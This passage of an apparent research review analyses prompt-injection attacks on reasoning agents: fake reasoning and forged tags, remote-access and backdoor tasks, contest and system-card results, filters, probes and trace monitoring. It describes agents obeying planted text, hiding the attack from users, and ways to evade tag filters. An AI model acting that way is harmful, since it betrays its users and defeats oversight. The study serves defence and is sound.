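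| | Success per run, with tags | Success per run, without tags | Leaks in the reasoning only | Leaks in the answer only | Leaks in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 3.8% | 17.4% | 66.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.5% | 9.8% | 21.9% | 68.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 10.6% | 11.8% | 22.3% | 67.9% | 9.8% |

Tags more than tripled the success rate on GLM-5.3-Flash, helped somewhat on Qwen3.8-27B, and made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The increase on GLM came mainly from the technical family, whose success rate rose from 1.2% to 17.5%. Some of those texts depended on nested tags, so removing the tags took away much of the attack. Illendula and colleagues were surprised that the tags had the largest effect on GLM, because its newer versions keep reasoning in a separate channel and no longer rely on these tags.

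This study can't show that writing planted text in the style of the agent's reasoning helps an attacker, because it has no condition in which the user makes the same claims in ordinary language. Several of the planted texts, such as the fake access logs, also don't read like reasoning.

About a fifth of the 629 leaks appeared only in the reasoning, so the overall success rate falls from 10.5% to 8.3% for an attacker who can't see the trace. An attacker who can see it gets the data even if the answer is a refusal, and a filter that checks only the answers would miss the leak. Illendula and colleagues saw reasoning traces that identified a probable attack but still included the protected data.

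They also warn that removing the tags can move leaks from the answer into the reasoning, since a larger share of the remaining leaks appeared only there. The counts support this for Qwen3.8-27B, where removing the tags raised the number of reasoning-only leaks from 18 to 33, although total leaks fell from 135 to 98. But on GLM-5.3-Flash, reasoning-only leaks fell from 19 to 11.

### Agents that read their own style in a document

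The second study was closer to the email assistant. An agent had to summarise a business document in which the attacker had hidden text. The agent ran on an isolated network with a simulated attacker's server and a code repository. In one task, the attacker wanted the agent to open a connection through which the server could run commands and read secrets. In the other, the attacker wanted it to copy a project, insert a backdoor (a hidden way in for the attacker), and send the altered code back to the repository.

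Illendula and colleagues wrote each attack as an ordinary set of instructions, presented as a security exercise. They then openly asked each target model to follow all the instructions and copied the reasoning it wrote. This gave them one text in the style of MiniMax-M2.5 and one in the style of GLM-5.2 for each task. They tested every text on both models, with and without reasoning tags, running each combination 50 times for a total of 1,200 runs. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the whole task.

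| Model and planted text | Remote access, tags | Remote access, no tags | Backdoor, tags | Backdoor, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, own style | 42% | 8% | 50% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, GLM's style | 20% | 6% | 14% | 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, ordinary instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, own style | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, MiniMax's style | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, ordinary instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

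The ordinary instructions failed in all 400 runs, including the 200 in which they were wrapped in reasoning tags. Instructions written in MiniMax's own style succeeded in 8–10% of runs without tags and 42–50% with them. Tags therefore made a large difference on MiniMax, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that style overrides them. GLM-5.2 was much more resistant, and imitating its style gave the attacker no advantage on the backdoor task.

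With 50 runs per combination, the true rate behind the 42% could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 56%, and the true rates behind the zeros could be as high as 7%. The runs in each combination also apparently repeat a single text, which is a more serious limitation. They show how reliably that text works on that model, but another trace from the same model might do much better or worse.

### What the user would have seen

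Illendula and colleagues also checked whether the agent's final answer mentioned the planted text. The next table shows the share of runs in which the answer did not mention it.

| Model and planted text | Remote access, tags | Remote access, no tags | Backdoor, tags | Backdoor, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, own style | 71% | 65% | 68% | 40% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, GLM's style | 80% | 91% | 77% | 84% |
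| MiniMax-M2.5, ordinary instructions | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, own style | 100% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| GLM-5.2, MiniMax's style | 92% | 22% | 86% | 42% |
| GLM-5.2, ordinary instructions | 18% | 0% | 4% | 6% |

(Fifty runs can't produce an odd percentage, so some of these figures must use a different number of runs.)

The agents nearly always warned the user about the ordinary instructions but seldom about text that resembled reasoning. Illendula and colleagues conclude that reasoning tags make agents less likely to disclose an attack, which holds for the text in MiniMax's style but not for the text in GLM's style. With MiniMax-style text, the effect was largest on GLM, whose rate of silence in the remote-access task rose from 22% without tags to 92% with them. With GLM-style text, tags made little difference on GLM, and MiniMax warned the user slightly more often when tags were present.

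An agent that doesn't mention the planted text hasn't necessarily followed it. GLM never mentioned the tagged text written in its own style during the remote-access task, yet only 16% of those attacks succeeded. In the other 84% of runs, it may have left the text out of its summary because it was irrelevant. The dangerous case is a successful attack followed by a summary that doesn't mention the text, and Illendula and colleagues don't report how often this happened. For tagged text in MiniMax's own style, the two tables imply that it happened in at least roughly 13% of remote-access runs and 18% of backdoor runs.

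Asking an agent afterwards to explain its action may not help much in detecting planted text. When models left a name off the list after a planted thought to do so, Hao and colleagues asked them why. The models acknowledged the planted reason in only 1–18% of cases, depending on the model, when it was openly hostile to humans, and in 14–71% when it sounded reasonable. When they didn't acknowledge it, they usually gave an unrelated explanation.

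### Style or plan

Illendula and colleagues acknowledge that their main comparison changes more than style. Text copied from MiniMax's reasoning matches MiniMax's style, but it also contains a detailed plan that MiniMax produced and a decision to go ahead. The ordinary instructions listed steps and hints but left the agent to work out the rest and decide whether to go ahead. A detailed plan might be more effective than such instructions in any style.

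The text copied from GLM is a partial control, because it also contains a plan. With tags, it succeeded on MiniMax in 14–20% of runs, compared with none for the ordinary instructions and 42–50% for MiniMax's own text. So a plan written as reasoning evidently worked better than plain instructions, and something specific to MiniMax's text made it work better still. That could be the phrasing or a plan better suited to how MiniMax uses its tools.

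*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that models recognise their own phrasing. The researchers told four open models that someone might have modified their reasoning, then asked whether this had happened. Even when another model's reasoning had replaced the whole trace, the models often did no better than chance. They also detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own. These results don't rule out an effect of style, because a model may respond differently to familiar phrasing without being able to report that it is familiar.

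In their agent experiment, Ye and colleagues used the same kind of command with and without the fake reasoning, so the jump from 0–2% to 56–70% didn't come from a better plan. But the fake reasoning added both a justification and a reasoning style. They separated the two only in chat, where rewriting the argument in normal prose removed most of its effect. The rewrite instruction also asked for less unusual terminology, which may have changed the content slightly.

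The most useful control would be to rewrite MiniMax's plan in GLM's style and GLM's plan in MiniMax's style, then test all four combinations of plan and style on both models. If success depends on the style regardless of the plan, that would strongly support the role-confusion explanation. Researchers should also test each plan as plain prose of the same length and detail, and as reasoning that describes the plan without deciding to carry it out. Each condition would need many independently written texts, and a probe or human readers could check that the rewriting changed the style as intended.

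### Whether models recover

When an attack fails, GLM-5.2 may have adopted the planted plan and then rejected it, or it may never have taken the text for its own reasoning. The success rates can't distinguish these cases, but restarting hijacked traces partway through could. Researchers have used this method on failed mathematics solutions.

The closest evidence comes from experiments that place text directly in the reasoning trace, and it isn't encouraging. Hao and colleagues found that models normally included the expected name in over 99% of lists. After a planted thought told them to omit it, two Qwen models included it in only 7–14% of lists, and DeepSeek-R1 in 26–44%.

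Nakash and colleagues found that some agents expressed hesitation or even objected in a thought, then carried out the harmful request anyway. Prompting agents to reflect on safety after every thought lowered the average success rate of the foot-in-the-door attack only from 82% to 80%. Using a separate model to judge each thought cut the success rate to 2–13%, but the model also wrongly flagged 16% of harmless thoughts.

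*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports a similar result in models edited to hold a false belief about what the user had asked for. A warning caused the models' written reasoning to show conflict, but the models still acted on the false belief.

Smaller models can recover better than larger ones. When Yang and colleagues planted a harmful question and a jailbreak in the reasoning of models working on harmless problems, the smallest models were the least likely to give a harmful answer. For one model family, the pattern reversed when the same kind of attack came through the user's message. A developer who compares models using only hostile user messages could therefore choose one that is more vulnerable to hostile text in its reasoning.

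### Why removing tags is only a partial defence

Software can delete anything that looks like a reasoning tag from emails, web pages and other tool results before the model reads them. This is easy and would have helped MiniMax-M2.5 considerably, since attack success rates on that model fell by about four-fifths without tags. But 8–10% of untagged attacks written in the model's own style still worked, and on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next the tags made no clear difference. Deleting tags also would not have affected the fake reasoning that Ye and colleagues used on agents, because it had none.

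A filter also has to recognise every version of a tag that still affects the model. Chang and colleagues randomly removed, replaced or inserted characters in 10% of each forged tag, enough to get past a simple filter, and the attacks still worked better than plain instructions. Checking only for the model's current tags isn't enough either, because GLM-5.3-Flash reacted strongly to tags that its model family no longer used.

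Illendula and colleagues suggest training a classifier to detect text in the style of the deployed model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues see a problem with having the model do this itself, because a model that learns to discount anything resembling reasoning may also start to discount its own. Its trace would then be a less reliable guide to what it does next. A separate filter avoids this problem because it can be applied only to text that came from a tool, leaving the model's real trace alone. It would still have to handle harmless documents that contain reasoning, such as a saved chat or a colleague's email thinking through a decision. An attacker could also rewrite the planted text until it passes the filter. In the chat tests, turning the planted text's clipped sentences into normal prose cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 26%, so evading the filter would probably weaken the attack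 without stopping it.

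## Competitions and developers' tests of current agents

Fake reasoning was also the most successful strategy in a large public contest of attacks on agents, though only by a small margin and mostly against models whose own reasoning was switched off. Contests and developers' release tests cover stronger models than most laboratory experiments. But their designers mainly want to rank models and find weaknesses, so readers have to infer the effect of reasoning from the results.

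### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest hosted by the security company Gray Swan. Several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes helped design it. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

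Each of the 41 scenarios began with an unfinished conversation between a user and an agent. In one, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker controls part of a marketing message in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to cause. The agent then had one turn, in which it could call tools several times.

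A stranger emailing somebody's assistant would know far less than the participants did, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for such attacks. The rate per attempt seems too low to serve as one, because it averages in beginners' efforts and abandoned drafts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5% of attempts, but participants eventually succeeded in 13 of its 37 scenarios (the results exclude four pilot scenarios). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5%, and participants succeeded against it in every scenario.

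### Attacks that the user must not notice

Most attacks had to pass two checks. A program checked for the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final response from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, with a threshold of 7. The response had to show no awareness of the injection and no sign of the harmful action. In some scenarios it also had to give the user a false explanation. Two of the 41 scenarios used only the language model. Seven used only the program, so attacks in them did not have to be concealed.

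The judge disregarded the agent's reasoning. If an agent wrote in its trace that an email looked like an attack, then obeyed the email and told the user nothing, the attack counted as concealed. The criterion therefore measures what a user would notice, and someone reading the traces might have caught some of these attacks.

The success rates are much lower than the rates of harmful action because an attack also had to be concealed to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the response, which gives its 8.5% success rate. For Opus 4.5, 24% of harmful actions passed that check, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The rates of harmful action are the relevant ones for irreversible damage, such as sending private mail to a stranger.

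The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated over attempts or submissions. Participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts but in 12.8% of submissions.

### Fake reasoning against models that mostly did not reason

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attacks into 27 strategies, with an average of four per attempt. Attempts that included fake reasoning succeeded 4.3% of the time, the highest rate for any strategy. Attempts that told the agent to stop thinking critically or to skip its safety reasoning came second, at 4.1%. Both strategies target the agent's reasoning, which might suggest that agents are weakest there.

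The evidence for that is weak. Attempts succeeded 3.2% of the time on average, and most strategies fell between 3% and 4.3%. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the habits of a few skilled people could produce a lead of this size. When the organisers later re-ran a selection of successful attacks on all the models, those with fake reasoning worked 27% of the time, slightly behind three other strategies at around 30%.

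Thinking was also off for ten of the 13 models. Those models had no reasoning trace that could conflict with the planted text, so the 4.3% figure is weak evidence about whether fake reasoning can override real reasoning.

Attack success rates varied widely among the three models with thinking on: 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did slightly better than Haiku with thinking off, so thinking alone did not determine the ranking.

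### Kimi K2 with and without thinking

In the re-run's one direct comparison, 30% of 2,449 attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 Thinking and 35% against Kimi K2 without thinking. This gap would be almost four standard errors if every attack were an independent test, but many were near copies of each other. One template, which tells the agent that it is inside a simulation with a control panel, accounted for 63 attacks and worked in 21 scenarios. The organisers also ran each attack only once per model, although attacks often failed when repeated on the model they had originally beaten.

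The pool of attacks was biased against the thinking version. It included 211 attacks that had already succeeded against Kimi K2 Thinking in the contest, but none selected for succeeding against the version without thinking, which hadn't taken part. The measured benefit of thinking would probably have been larger with a balanced pool.

But Moonshot trained the two versions as separate models, so some of the gap may come from the extra training. The comparison can't show the effect of turning thinking off in a single model.

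Broader comparisons of reasoning models with other models also fail to isolate the effect of reasoning, because models that reason are usually newer and have had more safety training. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the b3 benchmark of crowdsourced attacks, found that models with stronger reasoning tended to be more secure and that size made no consistent difference. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) found that reasoning models had only a small advantage: attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time on them and 45.5% on the others. Differences in age and safety training could easily explain that whole three-point gap.

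### One model, two settings

Anthropic has published tests that keep the model the same and change only the setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, includes results for two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. The tests covered three kinds of work:

- **Browser use.** Professional red-teamers wrote attacks for 129 web environments, and each model faced ten attempts in each. The rate per attempt counts only injections that the agent actually viewed.
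- **Coding.** Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had optimised it on the same scenarios against earlier models, including Sonnet 4.6.
- **Computer use.** Shade had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the agent works through a graphical screen.

The table gives the attack success rates without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

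| Test and model | Per attempt, thinking on | Per attempt, thinking off | Scenarios, thinking on | Scenarios, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% | 81 of 129 | 60 of 129 |
| Browser, Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 47.3% | 98 of 129 | 99 of 129 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.0% | 17.4% | 23 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 45.3% | 36 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.1% | 6.2% | 7 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
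| Computer use, Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 6 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

With thinking on, Opus 4.8 was much easier to attack in the browser and much harder to attack while coding. In computer use, thinking seems to make it slightly easier to attack when measured by attempts and slightly harder when measured by scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to attack while coding with thinking on, and its browser results hardly changed.

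### How certain the reversal is

Both browser runs of Opus 4.8 used the same 129 scenarios, of which 81 broke with thinking on and 60 with it off. The standard error of that gap should therefore depend on how many scenarios gave different results in the two settings. If *x* scenarios broke only with thinking on and *y* only with it off, then *x* − *y* is 21, and its standard error would be about √(*x* + *y*) if thinking made no difference. If the runs had instead used separate samples of 129 scenarios, the gap would be about 2.7 standard errors.

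Anthropic doesn't report *x* and *y*, but given the totals, *x* + *y* must be between 21 and 117. The gap is therefore between 1.9 and 4.6 standard errors. It would be 2.6 if a scenario's results in the two settings were independent. Presumably some scenarios are easy in both settings and others are hard in both, which would put the gap at more than 2.6 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

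Attacks on Opus 4.8 also worked more consistently with thinking on. In browser scenarios where at least one attack succeeded, an average of about five of the ten attempts succeeded with thinking and about four without.

The coding result is even firmer. In at least 15 scenarios, attacks succeeded only with thinking off, and given the totals, there can be at most two where they succeeded only with it on. The computer-use test has too few scenarios to show whether thinking makes a difference. A gap of two or three scenarios out of 14 could easily be chance, and making 200 attempts in each scenario doesn't help much if those attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

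Another reason to doubt the browser result is that thinking may not have been off in the "without thinking" run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from July, repeats the browser figures for Opus 4.8 and says the test ran through Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product. According to the company's September card for Fable 5.1, users can't disable thinking in Cowork. If that was already true when Anthropic tested Opus 4.8, it is unclear what the "without thinking" run measured. The two runs had rates of 31.5% and 17.8%, so something must have differed between them, but it may not have been simply whether thinking was on or off. The July browser figures for Opus 5, 3.7% with thinking and 4.3% without, are even harder to interpret because they are close enough to have come from two runs with the same setting.

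### The corrected figures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also corrects an error in the earlier coding and computer-use tests. Gray Swan had labelled some runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking", but a change in the default setting had turned on adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to think. The correction doesn't affect the older Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6.

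The September card gives new attack success rates for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, again measured without the safeguards designed to catch injections. It also adds a stronger version of the Shade coding attacker, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

| Test and model | Per attempt, thinking on | Per attempt, thinking off | Scenarios, thinking on | Scenarios, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
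| Coding, older attacker, Opus 5 | 2.68% | 3.61% | 27 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Coding, older attacker, Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.15% | 7 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, Opus 5 | 90.93% | 84.94% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 40.30% | 36 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.18% | 3.57% | 1 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Computer use, Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4.86% | 4 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

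The best evidence is Sonnet 5's result against the stronger attacker, where thinking halved the attacker's success rate. The gap would be about two standard errors even if the 200 attempts in a scenario had always succeeded or failed together. They clearly didn't, so it is probably more than two. Against the older attacker, more attacks succeeded with thinking than without, but the counts were only about 24 and 12 in 8,000 attempts.

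Both models did better with thinking in computer use, but these rates can also vary widely for other reasons. In July, Sonnet 5's mislabelled run had an attack success rate of 6.04%, against 2.25% for the run with thinking, even though the model could think in both. Adaptive thinking may protect a model less than the other run's setting, or the difference may be noise from a test with 14 scenarios.

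This comparison is becoming harder to make because developers can't turn thinking off in many of the newest models. Fable 5.1 is one of them, so it appears in the September card only with thinking on. Outside researchers who want to know how thinking affects these models will have to compare higher and lower thinking settings.

### When another model answers

Opus 5's coding figures partly reflect the behavior of Opus 4.8. Some recent Claude models run behind classifiers that look for dangerous requests about cybersecurity or biology and pass them to an older model, which is Opus 4.8 in coding tests. In September, Anthropic included this fallback in all its injection tests for the first time. With the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5.

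The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. Thinking was on in both runs, so the fallback probably caused the increase. The on–off comparison for Opus 5 in coding therefore mixes two models, one of which responds strongly to thinking. The 90.93% and 84.94% rates against the stronger attacker have the same problem, so they aren't good evidence that thinking made Opus 5 easier to attack.

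The effect on Fable models was even larger. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 followed the injection in 0.45% of coding attempts. Fable 5 has the same weights, but its fallback, a safeguard against misuse by users, made it more vulnerable to injections from third parties. With the fallback, its rate in September was 9.70%, because Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests.

For Fable 5.1, the stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and every success came from a response by Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the classifier selected which requests reached it. An injection good enough to make an agent run malicious code may be more likely to look like a cybersecurity request.

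The fallback made almost no difference on another benchmark, built from attacks in Gray Swan's public contests. Fable 5.1's attack success rate was 0.06% when the older model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did. The contest attacks had targeted other models, whereas Gray Swan had optimised Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models.

### What the safeguards change

Outside the model, Anthropic's main defence against injections is a set of probes that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an instruction. A classifier also blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Auto mode, now the default in the coding product Claude Code, combines the two.

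An earlier Anthropic browser test had already shown how much the quality of safeguards matters. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 8.0% of attempts with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The June browser test shows a similar pattern with harder attacks. The next table gives success rates per attempt, with the number of scenarios broken in brackets.

| Model and setting | No safeguards | Safeguards in use in June | Updated safeguards |
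|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, thinking on | 31.5% (81) | 0.5% (5) | 0.08% (1) |
| Opus 4.8, thinking off | 17.8% (60) | 0% (0) | 0.08% (1) |
| Sonnet 4.6, thinking on | 50.7% (98) | 24.7% (60) | 1.16% (7) |
| Sonnet 4.6, thinking off | 47.3% (99) | 10.9% (39) | 0.39% (2) |
| Mythos 5, thinking on | 29.7% (71) | 6.5% (25) | 0% (0) |

The updated safeguards nearly eliminate Opus 4.8's difference between thinking on and off, since almost no attacks succeed in either setting. With Sonnet 4.6, the June safeguards created a difference. Attacks succeeded in almost the same number of scenarios in both settings before the safeguards were added, but afterward they succeeded in 60 scenarios with thinking on and 39 with it off. The safeguards were therefore much less effective when the model was thinking, for reasons that are unclear. A developer who compared the two settings only without safeguards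 would have missed this.

Safeguards looked almost as good in September's browser test, which used 110 new environments. With auto mode on, none of 1,100 attack attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, while 2.64% succeeded without safeguards. But the red-teamers had developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and didn't revise them in response to auto mode, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker who adapted to it could succeed.

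The results with the stronger Shade attacker suggest the answer may be quite a lot. The next table shows how the probes alone performed against this attacker in coding.

| Model and setting | Per attempt, no probes | Per attempt, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking on | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5, thinking on | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, thinking off | 84.94% | 17.00% | 40 of 40 |
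| Sonnet 5, thinking on | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking off | 40.30% | 37.51% | 40 of 40 |

The probes stopped about four-fifths of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but less than a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 is the most robust of these models without probes, but with them it does only slightly better than Opus 5 when thinking and much worse when not thinking. Even against Fable 5.1, an attacker with 200 tries per scenario would succeed at least once in nine out of ten scenarios. These tests give the attacker far more information and attempts than a stranger would have, and repeated attempts would increase the risk of detection. The tables also don't show how often the safeguards interrupt harmless work, which a developer would need to know before making them stricter.

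Small differences in the number of broken scenarios can be misleading. In Anthropic's coding tests of Mythos 5, attacks succeeded in 0.45% of attempts without safeguards and 0.41% with them, yet the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from eight to eleven. The extra scenarios each had one success in 200 attempts with safeguards and none without, and a statistical test found no significant difference (p ≈ 0.45).

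### Where current agents stand

The contest-based benchmark compares models from different companies, all with thinking on. The September version has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports results only for models that participants did not attack in the contests, because many of the attacks were tailored to the models they targeted. Each reported rate is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

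| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without injection-specific safeguards but with the misuse classifiers and the fallback, while the other companies' models ran in their publicly available form. Anthropic published these figures about its own products, although Gray Swan ran the tests.

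Attack success rates depend heavily on the version of this benchmark. On the July version, which had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, Anthropic reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, less than half the September figure. Most of the attacks that still worked on Fable 5.1 were in graphical computer use, where 4.1% succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in ordinary tool use.

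In earlier tests, attack success varied widely with the kind of work the agent did. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in a coding test with 200 attempts. In graphical computer use with thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. One overall success rate for an agent would hide these differences, so a company running an email assistant would learn more from tests on tools like its own.

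### Why thinking helps in some tests and not in others

Differences in training explain much of the variation between models. Every model in the contest-based benchmark was thinking, yet attack success rates within 15 attempts ranged from 1% to over 50%. In the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its attack success rate, which could have been due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini. Training can't fully explain the results for Opus 4.8, however, since the same trained model gave opposite results in coding and in the browser.

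Another possibility is that the attacks were better suited to one setting. The Arena results show that an attack's origin can matter a great deal. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. If the red-teamers developed their browser attacks against agents with thinking on, and Gray Swan trained Shade mostly against agents with it off, that would explain the pattern in Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't say which settings they used. Sonnet 4.6 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it faced the same browser attacks and its results barely changed between the two settings. Researchers could test this by developing one set of attacks against each setting and trying both sets on both settings.

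An agent that thinks might also take more steps and so read more hostile text. That can't explain Opus 4.8's browser rates per attempt, because the June test counted only injections the agent had viewed. But thinking could keep an agent working longer after it reads the injection, giving it more chances to obey. The published results omit the number of steps, so nobody outside Anthropic can check this.

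The remaining explanation is that thinking makes an agent more competent at whatever it has decided to do, including the attacker's task. An attack succeeds only if the agent both accepts the injected instruction and manages to carry it out:

P(success) = P(accepts) × P(completes | accepts)

Thinking could reduce the first factor and increase the second. It would then look harmful in tests where the attacker's task is difficult, such as finding the right controls on an unfamiliar website, and helpful in tests where a single command is enough, as it may be in many coding scenarios. This may also be why thinking made Nemotron so much easier to attack in AgentDojo.

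Competence alone could explain Opus 4.8's browser result only if the agent accepted the injection equally often with thinking on and off. Even if it completed every task it accepted with thinking on, it would have completed only 57% (17.8/31.5) with thinking off, so it would have failed at least 43% of the tasks it was trying to do for the attacker. That seems high for a model this capable, unless the tasks were hard or the agent gave up easily. The newer computer-use results also count against this explanation. Thinking should improve competence at using a graphical interface more than at most other tasks, yet attacks succeeded less often on both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 when thinking was on.

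A developer could measure the second factor, competence, directly by giving the agent harmless versions of the attackers' tasks as ordinary user requests, with thinking on and off. If Opus 4.8 completed 90% of the tasks in both settings, competence would explain none of the browser gap. If it completed 90% with thinking and 55% without, competence would explain nearly all of the gap, and thinking would have had almost no effect on whether the agent accepted the injection.

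## Whether the reasoning trace reveals an attack

In the Arena and the planted-reasoning experiments, agents often didn't mention the hostile text in their final answers, so a normal-looking answer is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. Someone looking for attacks can check the tool calls or the reasoning trace instead, but the trace is worth reading only if it contains evidence that the calls don't.

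### What the trace adds to the tool calls

If the email assistant sends five private messages to a stranger, the tool call contains the stranger's address, which is enough to raise suspicion when compared with the user's request. Other calls are ambiguous. The assistant might mark an email as read because the user has dealt with it or because it followed an instruction in a marketing message, and the call looks the same in both cases. The trace before the call may give the reason.

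Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured this difference in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. One monitor received only the reasoning, another received only the tool calls, tool results and final answer, and a third received everything. Each monitor's score was the share of positive cases it flagged multiplied by the share of negative cases it did not flag, so random guessing scores 0.25. The reasoning-only monitor did significantly better than the actions-only monitor, and the monitor that received everything generally did best.

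Most of these tests looked for things that are usually hard to see in a model's actions, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer or whether the model had flattered the user. A hijacking can be much easier to see. Jia and colleagues asked language models to judge the tool calls that agents made in AgentDojo. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 separated planted actions from requested ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97–1.00. AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, and guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4o often couldn't tell the two apart. Against injections like these, the trace adds little to what a strong monitor can detect from the tool calls, and its main benefit is an earlier warning.

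How early the reasoning trace reveals an attack depends on the monitor. Jia and colleagues compared runs that started from the same point but ended differently, and showed monitors only the first part of the reasoning. They estimated that the best possible monitor would reach an AUC of 0.78 after reading the first 30% of the reasoning in banking tasks. GPT-4o performed at chance, while DeepSeek-v4-flash scored about 0.53 with its own thinking off and 0.74 with it on. The two weaker monitors fell significantly short of the estimated ceiling in every comparison, and the three stronger ones did so in 3 of 18. These results overstate the performance of every monitor that read the reasoning, because Jia and colleagues told it which instruction the attacker had planted.

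The warning also came much later in some tasks. With messaging tools, the strong monitors reached 0.77–0.78 after 256 tokens of reasoning, where the median trace had 834. In banking, they needed 1,024 tokens to reach 0.81–0.82, and the median trace had 1,432.

An agent whose trace mentions an injection doesn't necessarily take the attacker's action. In the banking cases that could go either way, the agent discussed the injection early in its trace in most runs where it complied and nearly half of those where it resisted. A mention is good evidence that the mailbox contains an attack but weak evidence that the agent will obey it. An operator might remove the email if the mailbox contains an attack, and stop the run if the agent seems likely to obey it.

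A monitor can let the agent continue several times from the same point and judge what it does, instead of interpreting its reasoning. With four continuations and GPT-5 as the judge, this came within 0.01–0.04 of the estimated ceiling, even though GPT-5 wasn't told what the injection was. Each check requires four continuations and four judgements, while a monitor that only reads needs one judgement. If the continuations run over several turns, they also need a copy of the agent's environment, so that a trial email doesn't reach a real person.

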